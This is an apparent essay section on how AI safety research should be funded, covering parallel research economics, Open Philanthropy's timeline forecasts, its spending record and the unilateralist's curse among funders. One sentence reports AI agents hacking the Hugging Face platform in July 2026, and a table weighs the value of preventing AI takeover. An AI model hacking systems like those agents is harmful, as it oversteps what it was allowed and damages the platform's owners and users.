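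### What economists learned about parallel research

Economists studied this choice during the Cold War, when the US military wanted new weapons quickly and didn't know which designs would work. In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the research organization RAND, published an example about a fighter aircraft. Scherer retells it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then finishes one design, a good one if it has found any. The first two columns of results below follow from these assumptions, and the last two add a charge for each month the aircraft takes.

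| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected months | Total if a month costs $1M | Total if a month costs $3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0M | 58.0 | $148.0M | $264.0M |
| 2 | $88.0M | 50.8 | $138.8M | $240.4M |
| 3 | $90.8M | 46.5 | $137.3M | $230.2M |
| 4 | $96.5M | 43.9 | $140.4M | $228.1M |
| 5 | $103.9M | 42.3 | $146.2M | $230.9M |

Building two prototypes is both cheaper and faster than building one, because the second makes it less likely that the Air Force will have to finish a poor design. As delay becomes more expensive, it is worth paying for more prototypes. Three are best when a month of delay costs $1 million, and four when it costs $3 million.

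Scherer objected that this example leaves out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design is poor and try again, up to three times. This would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months. It would be the cheapest of these plans if each month of delay cost less than about half a million dollars.

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) considers ten approaches that each have a 20 percent chance of success. A funder can reach an 89 percent chance of at least one success after one period by running all ten together, or after ten periods by running them one at a time. Running them one at a time costs less on average, because an early success makes the rest unnecessary. When 60 less promising trials are spread over six periods, the cheapest schedule runs 6 in the first period, then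 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. By this logic, a field close to its deadline should be running many approaches at once.

But the parallel strategy doesn't suit every project. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends it most clearly when the project seeks a large advance, when it is quite uncertain which option is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Much early AI safety research probably meets all three conditions, but a project that needs $100 million before it can show any results does not meet the third.

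A short horizon can also reduce the value of success. In Scherer's formula, benefits start when a project is finished and end at the funder's horizon. If transformative AI merely makes a project obsolete, its earlier arrival leaves less time for benefits, so fewer parallel attempts are worth funding. But if success before the deadline affects how the whole transition goes, it is worth as much as before, and the case for parallel attempts gets stronger. Funders who worry about catastrophe usually have the second situation in mind, but many ordinary grants are closer to the first.

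### From several strategies to several funders

A single funder can hedge by backing several strategies. Scherer points out that one agency can run parallel projects, as can many competing firms. Wartime and pandemic research programs have often combined many approaches with central control, and Coefficient Giving already has teams that plan for different timelines. To argue that the need to hedge is a reason to give several people the power to decide, critics of centralization need evidence that one organization's bets tend to share errors that separate organizations would avoid.

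Scherer wrote in 1966 that when one organization runs several approaches at once, they tend to follow "a fairly narrow conceptual line" that its professional leaders favor. His only example, given in a footnote, was the US Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, a way of protecting missile warheads from heat as they reenter the atmosphere. He didn't compare organizations systematically.

Better data come from biomedical research. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large automated experiment. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time when they had authors in common and 88.9 percent of the time when they did not. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replication were about six times higher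 for the claims with the most independent teams than for those with the least. Using diverse methods made a similar difference.

These findings show that agreement within a close group is weaker evidence than it looks. But the study looked at research teams rather than funders, and it was observational, so other differences between the communities may explain part of the gap. A central funder might also avoid the problem by paying for independent teams and methods.

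Advocates of having more large funders argue that several capable people will still hedge better in separate organizations than in one, where they share colleagues, leaders and a sense of what the organization wants. They add that a dominant funder influences projects before anyone applies, because grantees plan around what it is likely to approve. If so, a portfolio that looks varied may contain only ideas that fit one organization's taste.

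However, new funders may hire from the same small pool of grantmakers, many of whom have read the same arguments and trust the same forecasts. There are surely plenty of capable people outside these circles, as advocates point out, but new funders gain independence only if they hire those people.

Funders who never speak to one another could still make the same error if they start from the same understanding of the problem. Something similar happened in a software engineering experiment, in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used these versions to test whether programs written separately fail separately. Each version was very reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults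 in an N-version software experiment*, report that several failed on the same input substantially more often than chance would predict.

There is also some evidence that close connections help when time is short. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups working on a complex problem, in which less successful members copied more successful ones. Groups that shared information quickly did better in the short run and worse in the long run, because they settled on a good answer before they had searched widely. This favors a tightly coordinated field on a short horizon. But copying success only works if people can see who is succeeding, which is often hard in AI safety.

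Separate funders can also fail to produce a varied portfolio. If three funders each choose at random among three equally good approaches, they have only a 22 percent chance of covering all three. If they all back the approach that looks best, they will cover only one. A central funder can deliberately support its second and third choices. Separate funders can do the same if they tell each other their plans, but they must share information without adopting each other's opinions.

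The earlier numbers show how much hedging and decentralizing each add to the chance of success. Suppose there is enough money for every approach to keep its 0.3 chance. One funder with one approach has a 30 percent chance of success. If it backs three approaches that share an assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true, its chance rises to 47 percent. Three funders who each back one approach, with independent assumptions, have a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Hedging inside one organization therefore provides nearly half of the total gain. Funders who hire from the same pool would share some assumptions, so their chance would be between 47 and 66 percent.

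Whether a shorter horizon worsens the central funder's position depends on what that funder would have done with more time. The next table compares the single funder, which has three approaches, with the three separate funders. In the first row, funders that fail start the next two-year round with new assumptions. In the second, all funders keep their original assumptions throughout. The last column, *C(H)/P(H)*, is the ratio of what the centralized arrangement achieves to what the pluralistic one achieves.

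| Horizon and behavior | One funder | Three funders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, funders revise their assumptions | 96% | Over 99% | 0.96 |
| 10 years, funders never revise them | 50% | 87% | 0.57 |
| 2 years, no time to revise | 47% | 66% | 0.71 |

If funders learn from failure, the critics are right that a short horizon makes centralization riskier. A central funder does almost as well as three separate ones over ten years, but much worse over two. If funders never change their assumptions, the ratio of the central funder's performance to that of the separate funders instead rises from 0.57 to 0.71 as the horizon shrinks, because extra time mainly helps the separate funders, who started with more than one view. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a central funder that is good at correcting its mistakes, since a shorter horizon hurts that funder most.

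## How well have large funders judged timing and strategy so far?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began supporting AI safety in 2015. Few other philanthropists cared about the subject then, so much of the field's money depended on its guesses about when advanced AI would arrive and what work would matter. It took advanced AI seriously years before most people with comparable wealth did, but it expanded too slowly once AI began advancing rapidly.

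### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological analogies such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then estimated how much computation developers could afford each year, given rising spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible once developers can afford enough computation to train it. She estimated a 10 percent chance of this by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by about 2050.

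When Ajeya Cotra released her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux." Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in *Biological Anchors*, thought it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called her method the best available for making a best guess about timelines. He argued in a follow-up for skeptics that *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

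Cotra's method has held up better than the date it forecast. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecast with what happened. Effective computation counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. At constant rates, a gap that takes 20 years to close at the slower pace takes 11 at the faster one.

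Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. She had said she spent the least time on this part of the model, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. When another analyst put newer data into a successor to her model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

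Cotra changed her mind fairly quickly. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. A later revision made the probabilities for 2028 and the early 2030s about five times as high as in the 2020 model, which works out to roughly 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2031 or 2032. That revision was for a less demanding milestone, so her views probably changed somewhat less than it appears.

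The 2020 forecast could still be right. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, points out that Cotra's definition required AI capable of raising world economic growth to 20–30 percent a year, and his own median estimate for that is still around 2045. But a funder needs to know when its grants will stop mattering, which could happen well before growth reaches that rate.

### Did the forecast control the money?

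Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first AI safety organizations. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, December 2025), he charged that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had held bad beliefs about AI, and that those beliefs controlled funding. His examples were Cotra's report and one by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

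He asked for evidence against his account, but set a demanding standard. He wanted to know whether views favoring shorter timelines or a higher risk had ever controlled substantial funding, or received Open Philanthropy's public backing, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Showing that some staff had argued for such views wasn't enough.

The reports were part of the organization's work. Carlsmith has written that his team's job was to investigate and document the main beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes.

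Many people in the same circles expected AI much sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Yudkowsky with results from an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford. Eight participants each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035, and the middle of the group was 2034. These results are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford but weaker evidence about funding, since the institute did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

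The philosopher William MacAskill remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy who had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the organization or advised it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked listeners to keep this private, because they feared that other actors would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If such caution was common, outsiders who relied on the funder's published views were planning around a forecast that some of its own advisers thought too long.

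The evidence above concerns opinions, but Yudkowsky had asked about grants. The best evidence about grants is a public statement from 2016, in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and said he would not have given AI such a high priority without this belief. So Open Philanthropy made AI a major cause because of what might happen before 2036, even though its staff thought a later date more likely.

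A reply to Yudkowsky, evidently by Karnofsky, says he spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organization should do if it had ten, five or three years left. Another commenter, who seems to have known the staff well, thought that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because those scenarios seemed easier to influence. The commenter admitted to giving evidence for only some of this. A count of grants by assumed timeline would be more convincing than anyone's memory.

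The evidence is enough to reject the simplest version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy gave money as though AI were 30 years away. Yudkowsky's other complaint is harder to test. He thinks researchers who depend on a funder learn which conclusions it likes, and that the funder selects people who already agree with it. Staff did worry about this. When a researcher who had worked at a center funded by Open Philanthropy asked a staff member for an opinion, the staff member declined to give one, to keep grantees from fitting their views to the funder's. The refusal frustrated the researcher. Small funders rarely have this problem, because a grantee who disagrees with one can apply to another.

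More funders would have improved the forecast if some of them had come from the minority who expected fast progress. If the eight people in Ord's exercise had each controlled an eighth of the money, six of them would have been planning for AGI by 2035. But those eight were unusual. A commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2020 model projected billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while in 2022 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Independent donors with conventional views would probably have had longer timelines than Open Philanthropy.

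### Spending too slowly

The clearest error Open Philanthropy has admitted concerns its pace. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a narrower category than the $168 million it reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. He thought this pace was too slow and that the organization was now "playing catchup." He also regretted that no one on staff had been clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft, though the organization had recognized its importance early.

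Berger attributed the slow spending on research mainly to Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring qualified senior people and its disappointment with earlier technical grants. Staff didn't adjust quickly enough as better AI models made safety research more productive. He didn't cite a median timeline of 2050 as a reason, and someone with five-year timelines could have made the same mistake.

The staffing problem was several years old by then. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff who made them doubled, which is at least 3.5 times as much grantmaking per person. A search for a senior outsider to lead technical AI safety grants later failed, and an existing employee took over in late 2024.

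More funders would probably have helped here. A second organization with its own staff could have paid for technical research while Open Philanthropy was searching for a leader, and it might not have shared Open Philanthropy's disappointment with earlier grants. But both would have been recruiting grantmakers from the same small pool.

Having two funders can also cause delay if each leaves the work to the other. Open Philanthropy made this mistake with lead poisoning. It commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but held back at first because GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was already making grants in the area. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy took another two and a half years to start work in earnest, though he thought each decision to wait had looked reasonable by itself.

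Coefficient Giving has since increased its funding, and expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024. This suggests that a central funder can correct course after spending too slowly. But the correction took more than three years from the release of ChatGPT, which would have been too long if timelines had been two years.

Some early bets also look good now. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports that when AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped get started, as one of two key outside organizations. Berger credits early grants with building the pool of people who could advise governments when AI became a political issue in 2023. He is judging his own organization, but few other funders were paying for such work at the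 time.

### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to gain influence. It hoped a close partnership would help it improve OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

People still disagree about whether this grant was a mistake. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* criticized it based on the funder's own 1,700-word justification. One commenter replied that readers could not judge the grant fairly without knowing what it was for, and worried they would conclude that OpenAI was bad, that this had always been obvious, and that the grantmakers were therefore to blame. The commenter was also uneasy that the justification seemed to treat open-source AGI as compatible with safety. Fowler argued that Open Philanthropy's close relationship with OpenAI gave it much better information than outside forecasters had, so the forecasters'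 failure to foresee trouble was a weak excuse for the funder.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is hard to judge because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without it. The company is racing to build more powerful AI, but the outcome might have been the same or worse without the grant. Critics can reasonably ask why Open Philanthropy expected a minority voice on the board to be worth so much, though defenders can reply that there were few other ways to influence a leading AI developer at the time.

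Having more funders could have limited the damage if this grant was a mistake. It would not have prevented the grant, since any funder with enough money could have made it. When one funder dominates a field and also has a partnership with a company, that company's critics may wonder where else they can get money.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was briefly the second very large funder in this area. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022 when his fraud came to light. Some grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they later had to return.

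Open Philanthropy had badly misjudged the fund's future. Berger wrote that his colleagues had expected the fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, and that its collapse cut their estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. They usually assume that the value of money in a field grows with the logarithm of the total. If total funding is *S*, one more dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/*S*, so by this reasoning the collapse more than doubled the value of each dollar Open Philanthropy granted.

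It did help some of the stranded organizations, and in early 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments in this area. But according to Berger, its grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much by the end of 2023, because it had spent the year mainly on hiring. Replacing a lost funder can take more than a year.

Having several funders mattered most in this case. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given period. If one funder holds all the money, the field has a 10 percent chance of losing all its funding. With two equal and independent funders, that chance falls to 1 percent, though the field also has an 18 percent chance of losing half. The average loss is still 10 percent, but the field is much less likely to be left without a funder who can rescue its best projects.

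Real funders are less independent than that. Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz still held a lot of the company's stock. FTX's promises had made money seem plentiful, which led Open Philanthropy to lower its standards. During that period it helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, which it later asked the owner to sell. Today's funders may have a similar weakness, since much of the new money they expect depends on the share prices of a few AI companies.

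Coefficient Giving now relies somewhat less on one couple's money. Donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. In 2025, it directed more than $200 million from such donors across all its causes. Having more donors protects grantees if one leaves, but the same staff still advise on the grants.

### Which timeline should a funder plan for?

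The Cotra episode suggests that a funder should not stake everything on its median date. It could ask where its money would do the most good. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The paper uses "leverage" for the good that an effort would do if a given scenario came true, so a funder must multiply it by the scenario's probability.

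The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, because preventing one achieves less if a dictator or a pandemic ruins the future anyway. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how likely the world is to avoid such failures. Each row in the table assumes no AI takeover and that the rows above it went well. Mia's figure comes first.

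| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

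(Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 a little.)

By these estimates, averting a takeover is worth 29 to 54 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A funder who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. If the funder thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, a cut of 0.65 to 0.77 points would be enough.

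Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may well clear the higher bar and should focus on short timelines. It suggests that funders who want to prevent a takeover focus instead on scenarios close to 2035. If timelines are short, people are scarce, and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organizations can hire and train them. By 2035 those organizations would have had time to grow, and money might also pay for large amounts of work by AI systems that people can control. For work that would make the future better if no takeover happens, Forethought tentatively favors 2045.

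The numbers are rough, and Forethought says the ranking could have changed if it had made the estimates on another day. Its practical point about spending is easier to check and looks somewhat weaker in 2026, because Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year. That is still far from tens of billions, and it is too early to know how much of the money grantees will use well.

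Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree widely and many are themselves very unsure. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, at the time put a 28 percent chance on the current US presidential term, 35 percent on the next and 37 percent on later ones. By those estimates, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong term. Kokotajlo's timelines have since shortened.

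Ord wants funders to hedge against AI arriving early, when the world is least prepared. He suspects that the AI safety field already does this and may even be betting on early arrival. Slow projects often lose less value than people assume. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. New research fields and organizations can also keep growing for decades. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has attracted more than 10,000 people since Ord and MacAskill founded it in 2009.

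Some people who accept Ord's broad distribution still think that most of the field should focus on short timelines. They argue that such work usually remains useful if AI takes longer, that work designed for a distant future helps less if AI arrives soon, and that only long-timeline work can wait. This argument is persuasive for safety research on current models, but less so for projects that need many years in sequence, such as training young researchers or building a field in another country, because spending more money later can't shorten them.

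The Multiplier essay quantifies this dispute using weights adapted from Coefficient Giving's 2024 staff survey, but the conclusion depends heavily on those weights. Changing the weight before 2029 from 3 to 1.5 and the weight after 2036 from one-third to two-thirds would lower the share of importance before 2029 from 44 to 24 percent and raise the share after 2036 from 13 to 28 percent. Smaller funders who adopt the original weights also adopt any errors one large funder's staff made.

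### Choosing an arrangement that may have to last

A funder can revise its portfolio every year, but it's much harder to rebuild a field's funding system. An arrangement that donors choose because they think only two years remain may still be in place fifteen years later.

Suppose centralized decisions do 20 percent more good per year than pluralistic funding for the first two years, and pluralistic funding does 10 percent more per year after that because funders have had time to notice one another's mistakes. Suppose also that whichever arrangement is weaker in a given year does one unit of good that year.

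| Arrangement | Total if 2 years remain | Total if 15 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized throughout | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| Pluralistic throughout | 2.0 | 16.3 |
| Centralized for 2 years, then pluralistic | 2.4 | 16.7 |

If donors have to choose once and for all, centralization is better only when the chance of a two-year horizon is above 69 percent. If they count good done in the two-year case three times as heavily, as the survey weights might suggest, the threshold falls to 43 percent. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 10 percent chance within three years, so he would choose pluralistic funding either way. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, could fall on either side of the lower threshold. Both thresholds depend on the advantages of 20 and 10 percent, which are made up.

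Centralizing for two years and then switching does at least as well as either alternative on both horizons, but only if switching is easy. Open Philanthropy took years to hire enough grantmakers, even with plenty of money, which suggests that switching is hard. Funders that had closed in the meantime would have to start again from nothing. Donors who want to centralize for an emergency would therefore do well to keep some independent funders staffed and making grants during it, even if those funders look slightly less effective at the time.

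## Do more independent funders rescue good projects or let harmful ones through?

An independent funder gives rejected projects another chance, which helps if the first funder was wrong to reject them and does damage if it was right. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how often funders misjudge projects and how much harm the bad ones can do.

### How many people have to say yes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. Any one reviewer can approve a project in a polyarchy, while a hierarchy requires approval at every level. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability *p*, a polyarchy funds it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*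 (1988), they added committees and asked how much agreement a committee should require.

Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones.

| Who has to approve | Good projects that get money | Bad projects that get money |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 83% |
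| At least three of five | 94% | 16% |

Adding a second independent funder makes a difference only to projects that the first funder rejects and the second approves. Let *a* be the share of proposals that are good, *G* the net gain from funding a good project and *L* the net loss from funding a bad one. If each funder approves good projects with probability *p* and bad ones with probability *q*, the second funder does more good than harm when

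*a·G·p(1 − p) > (1 − a)·L·q(1 − q)*

In the example, the second funder adds 16 percent of the good projects and 21 percent of the bad ones. If a good project does as much good as a bad one does harm, the second funder helps only when more than 57 percent of proposals are good. That threshold drops to 21 percent if the good is five times as large as the harm, and rises to 87 percent if the harm is five times as large as the good.

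Sah and Stiglitz also point out that the two systems make the same decision when both reviewers agree. The systems differ only on projects that split the reviewers, so a polyarchy is better if those projects are worth funding on average.

A second funder is more useful when the first is strict. If each funder approves only 40 percent of good projects and 5 percent of bad ones, the second adds 24 percent of the good projects and less than 5 percent of the bad. If a good project does as much good as a bad one does harm, the second funder helps on balance if at least 17 percent of proposals are good. Coefficient Giving expects to stay strict, refusing even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser said some organizations could do useful work with more money, but not enough useful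 work to meet his organization's funding bar. Others were waiting for staff to have time to reassess them. Rejection by the largest funder is therefore fairly weak evidence that a project is bad.

Even so, a second funder sees a weaker set of proposals. If half of all proposals are good and the first funder approves 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones, only 22 percent of those it rejects are good. A sensible second funder would therefore raise its standards. Under Sah and Stiglitz's simplest assumptions about errors, the funders could raise their standards until each approved half of the good projects and none of the bad. Together, two such funders would support 75 percent of the good projects and none of the bad.

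When reviewers adjust their standards like this, a polyarchy does better than a hierarchy if fewer than half of proposals are good, and worse if more than half are. The cutoff of one half assumes that a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and that errors follow a particular distribution. If standards are fixed, a better set of proposals favors the polyarchy instead. Independent funders can therefore handle many weak proposals if they know how weak the proposals are and adjust their standards to match.

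These calculations assume the funders judge independently. If the second funder copied the first one's verdict half the time, it would rescue half as many good projects and let through half as many bad ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many independent funders looks most dangerous when a project is harmful. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which any member can take an action alone. Everyone wants to do good, and their estimates of the action's value are unbiased but contain random error. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong.

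If each of *N* funders has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five funders and a 5 percent chance each, the project gets through about 23 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give a starker case in which the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates. One person would go ahead about 16 percent of the time, but among four people the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

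One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The reverse problem arises when any one funder can block a project. This rule protects against harmful projects, but it also blocks many good ones. If five funders must all agree, and each independently approves 80 percent of good projects, only 33 percent of good projects get money.

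Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may take too long, and people who have heard all the same facts can still disagree.
- Each person can demand a higher estimated value before acting, on the assumption that everyone else is less enthusiastic. In one version of their model, the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four, where 1 is the typical size of an error.
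- People can keep their own opinions but follow a group decision, such as a majority vote or the rules of an existing institution. If they can't hold a vote, they can try to predict how it would go.

In the paper's simulations, a majority vote among five people does almost as well as someone who knows the true value. If each of five funders wrongly approves a harmful project 5 percent of the time, a majority would approve it about 0.1 percent of the time.

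Another remedy in the paper is to let the tallest member of the group decide. This amounts to centralization, so advocates of more funders aren't quite right to say that the paper never proposes a single decider. The rule removes the curse because adding people no longer adds chances of a mistake. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the tallest person's biases and errors would go unchecked, and that people are unlikely to accept such a rule.

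The paper also admits that conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them probably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including the threat of losing money and promotion, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere. Anyone who wants to stop a project should have to say what specific harm it would do.

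Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. Even if acting alone has usually been good, that is little reassurance about projects with permanent effects. One commenter on the critical essay argued that the inventor of the machine gun mostly sped up something others would soon have invented, whereas some new technologies could decide humanity's future. For most grants, though, the demand for a specific harm is reasonable, because an unusual research project that probably won't work is very different from a release of rabbits.

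### Can a few funders check one another?

Advocates of more large funders accept that the unilateralist's curse is a real risk, but say it is a reason to have a handful of professional funders instead of one or hundreds. There would probably be fewer than fifteen large ones, and if they share their assessments of projects, they hardly act unilaterally. A lone funder has no peer who can talk it out of a mistake.

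Having only a few funders is not much protection by itself. If fifteen funders each have an independent 5 percent chance of approving a harmful project, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Protection therefore depends on how much the funders listen to one another. Suppose five such funders share their views, and a funder that is alone in supporting a project backs down half the time. The harmful project still gets funded 12 percent of the time. Lone supporters would have to back down 87 percent of the time to reduce the risk to 5 percent, the same as with a single funder.

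That comparison may be unfair to the five funders, because a lone funder that never hears criticism from equals might make more mistakes than each of them would. It can ask outsiders for advice, but grantees who depend on its money have reason to soften their criticism. We don't know how much these problems raise its error rate. The advocates are right that funders can largely avoid the curse by deferring to one another, but sharing assessments won't help if each funder then does what it had already planned.

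Warnings are also hard to share. In a 2023 discussion, grantmakers and others pointed out that concerns are often about a particular person, and that the applicant may find out who raised them. They also noted that grantmakers usually stop investigating once a project is clearly below the bar, which may be well before they know whether it would do harm. Even on a shared platform such as Lightcone Commons, other funders would learn little about danger from a list of rejections unless someone did the extra work of investigating it.

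### What a short horizon changes

If timelines are short, a founder who is wrongly rejected may not have time to reapply. Suppose a founder can reapply once to the same funder after a year and get a fresh review, and a good project does one unit of good per remaining year. With ten years left and an 80 percent approval rate, a good project does 9.44 units of good on average with one funder. With two funders reviewing it at once, it does 9.6 units, or 2 percent more. The second funder adds 9 percent with two years left and 20 percent with one year left. Bad projects also get their second chance sooner, so adding the second funder is worthwhile only if Sah and Stiglitz's condition holds.

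When projects can do lasting damage, short timelines weaken the case for adding an independent funder, because less time remains to repair the damage. Suppose a bad project does five times as much harm as a good one does good. Each year there is a 30 percent chance that somebody repairs the damage, and only damage that remains when transformative AI arrives matters. The chance that it remains is 3 percent if transformative AI arrives in ten years and 49 percent if it arrives in two. If each funder approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, adding a second independent funder helps when at least 16 percent of proposals are good on the ten-year timeline, or at least 76 percent on the two-year timeline.

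A project that accelerates AI leaves everyone else less time for their work. Bringing transformative AI forward by one month removes less than 1 percent of the remaining time if it is ten years away, but about 4 percent if it is two years away.

Short timelines are therefore a reason to require more agreement before funding dangerous projects. A central funder can get some of this agreement internally by having two colleagues approve each project. If each wrongly approves 30 percent of bad projects and they judge independently, only 9 percent get through. But the colleague who signs off usually relies on the account of the one who investigated the project, so their errors probably overlap. Coefficient Giving's lighter approval process is faster, but it leaves fewer chances for someone inside to object.

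### Haste as a source of error

Time pressure may also make each reviewer less accurate. Suppose hurried reviewers approve 70 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones, instead of 80 percent and 30 percent. The table below shows the average net gain per proposal if half of proposals are good and a bad project loses as much as a good one gains.

| Who has to approve | Careful review | Hurried review |
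|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| A single reviewer | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Both of two reviewers | 0.275 | 0.165 |

In this example, a single careful reviewer does better than hurried reviewers under any of these rules, and care matters much more than the number of people who must agree. Haste also worsens the unilateralist's curse. If it doubles each funder's chance of approving a harmful project from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five funders approves it rises from 23 to 41 percent.

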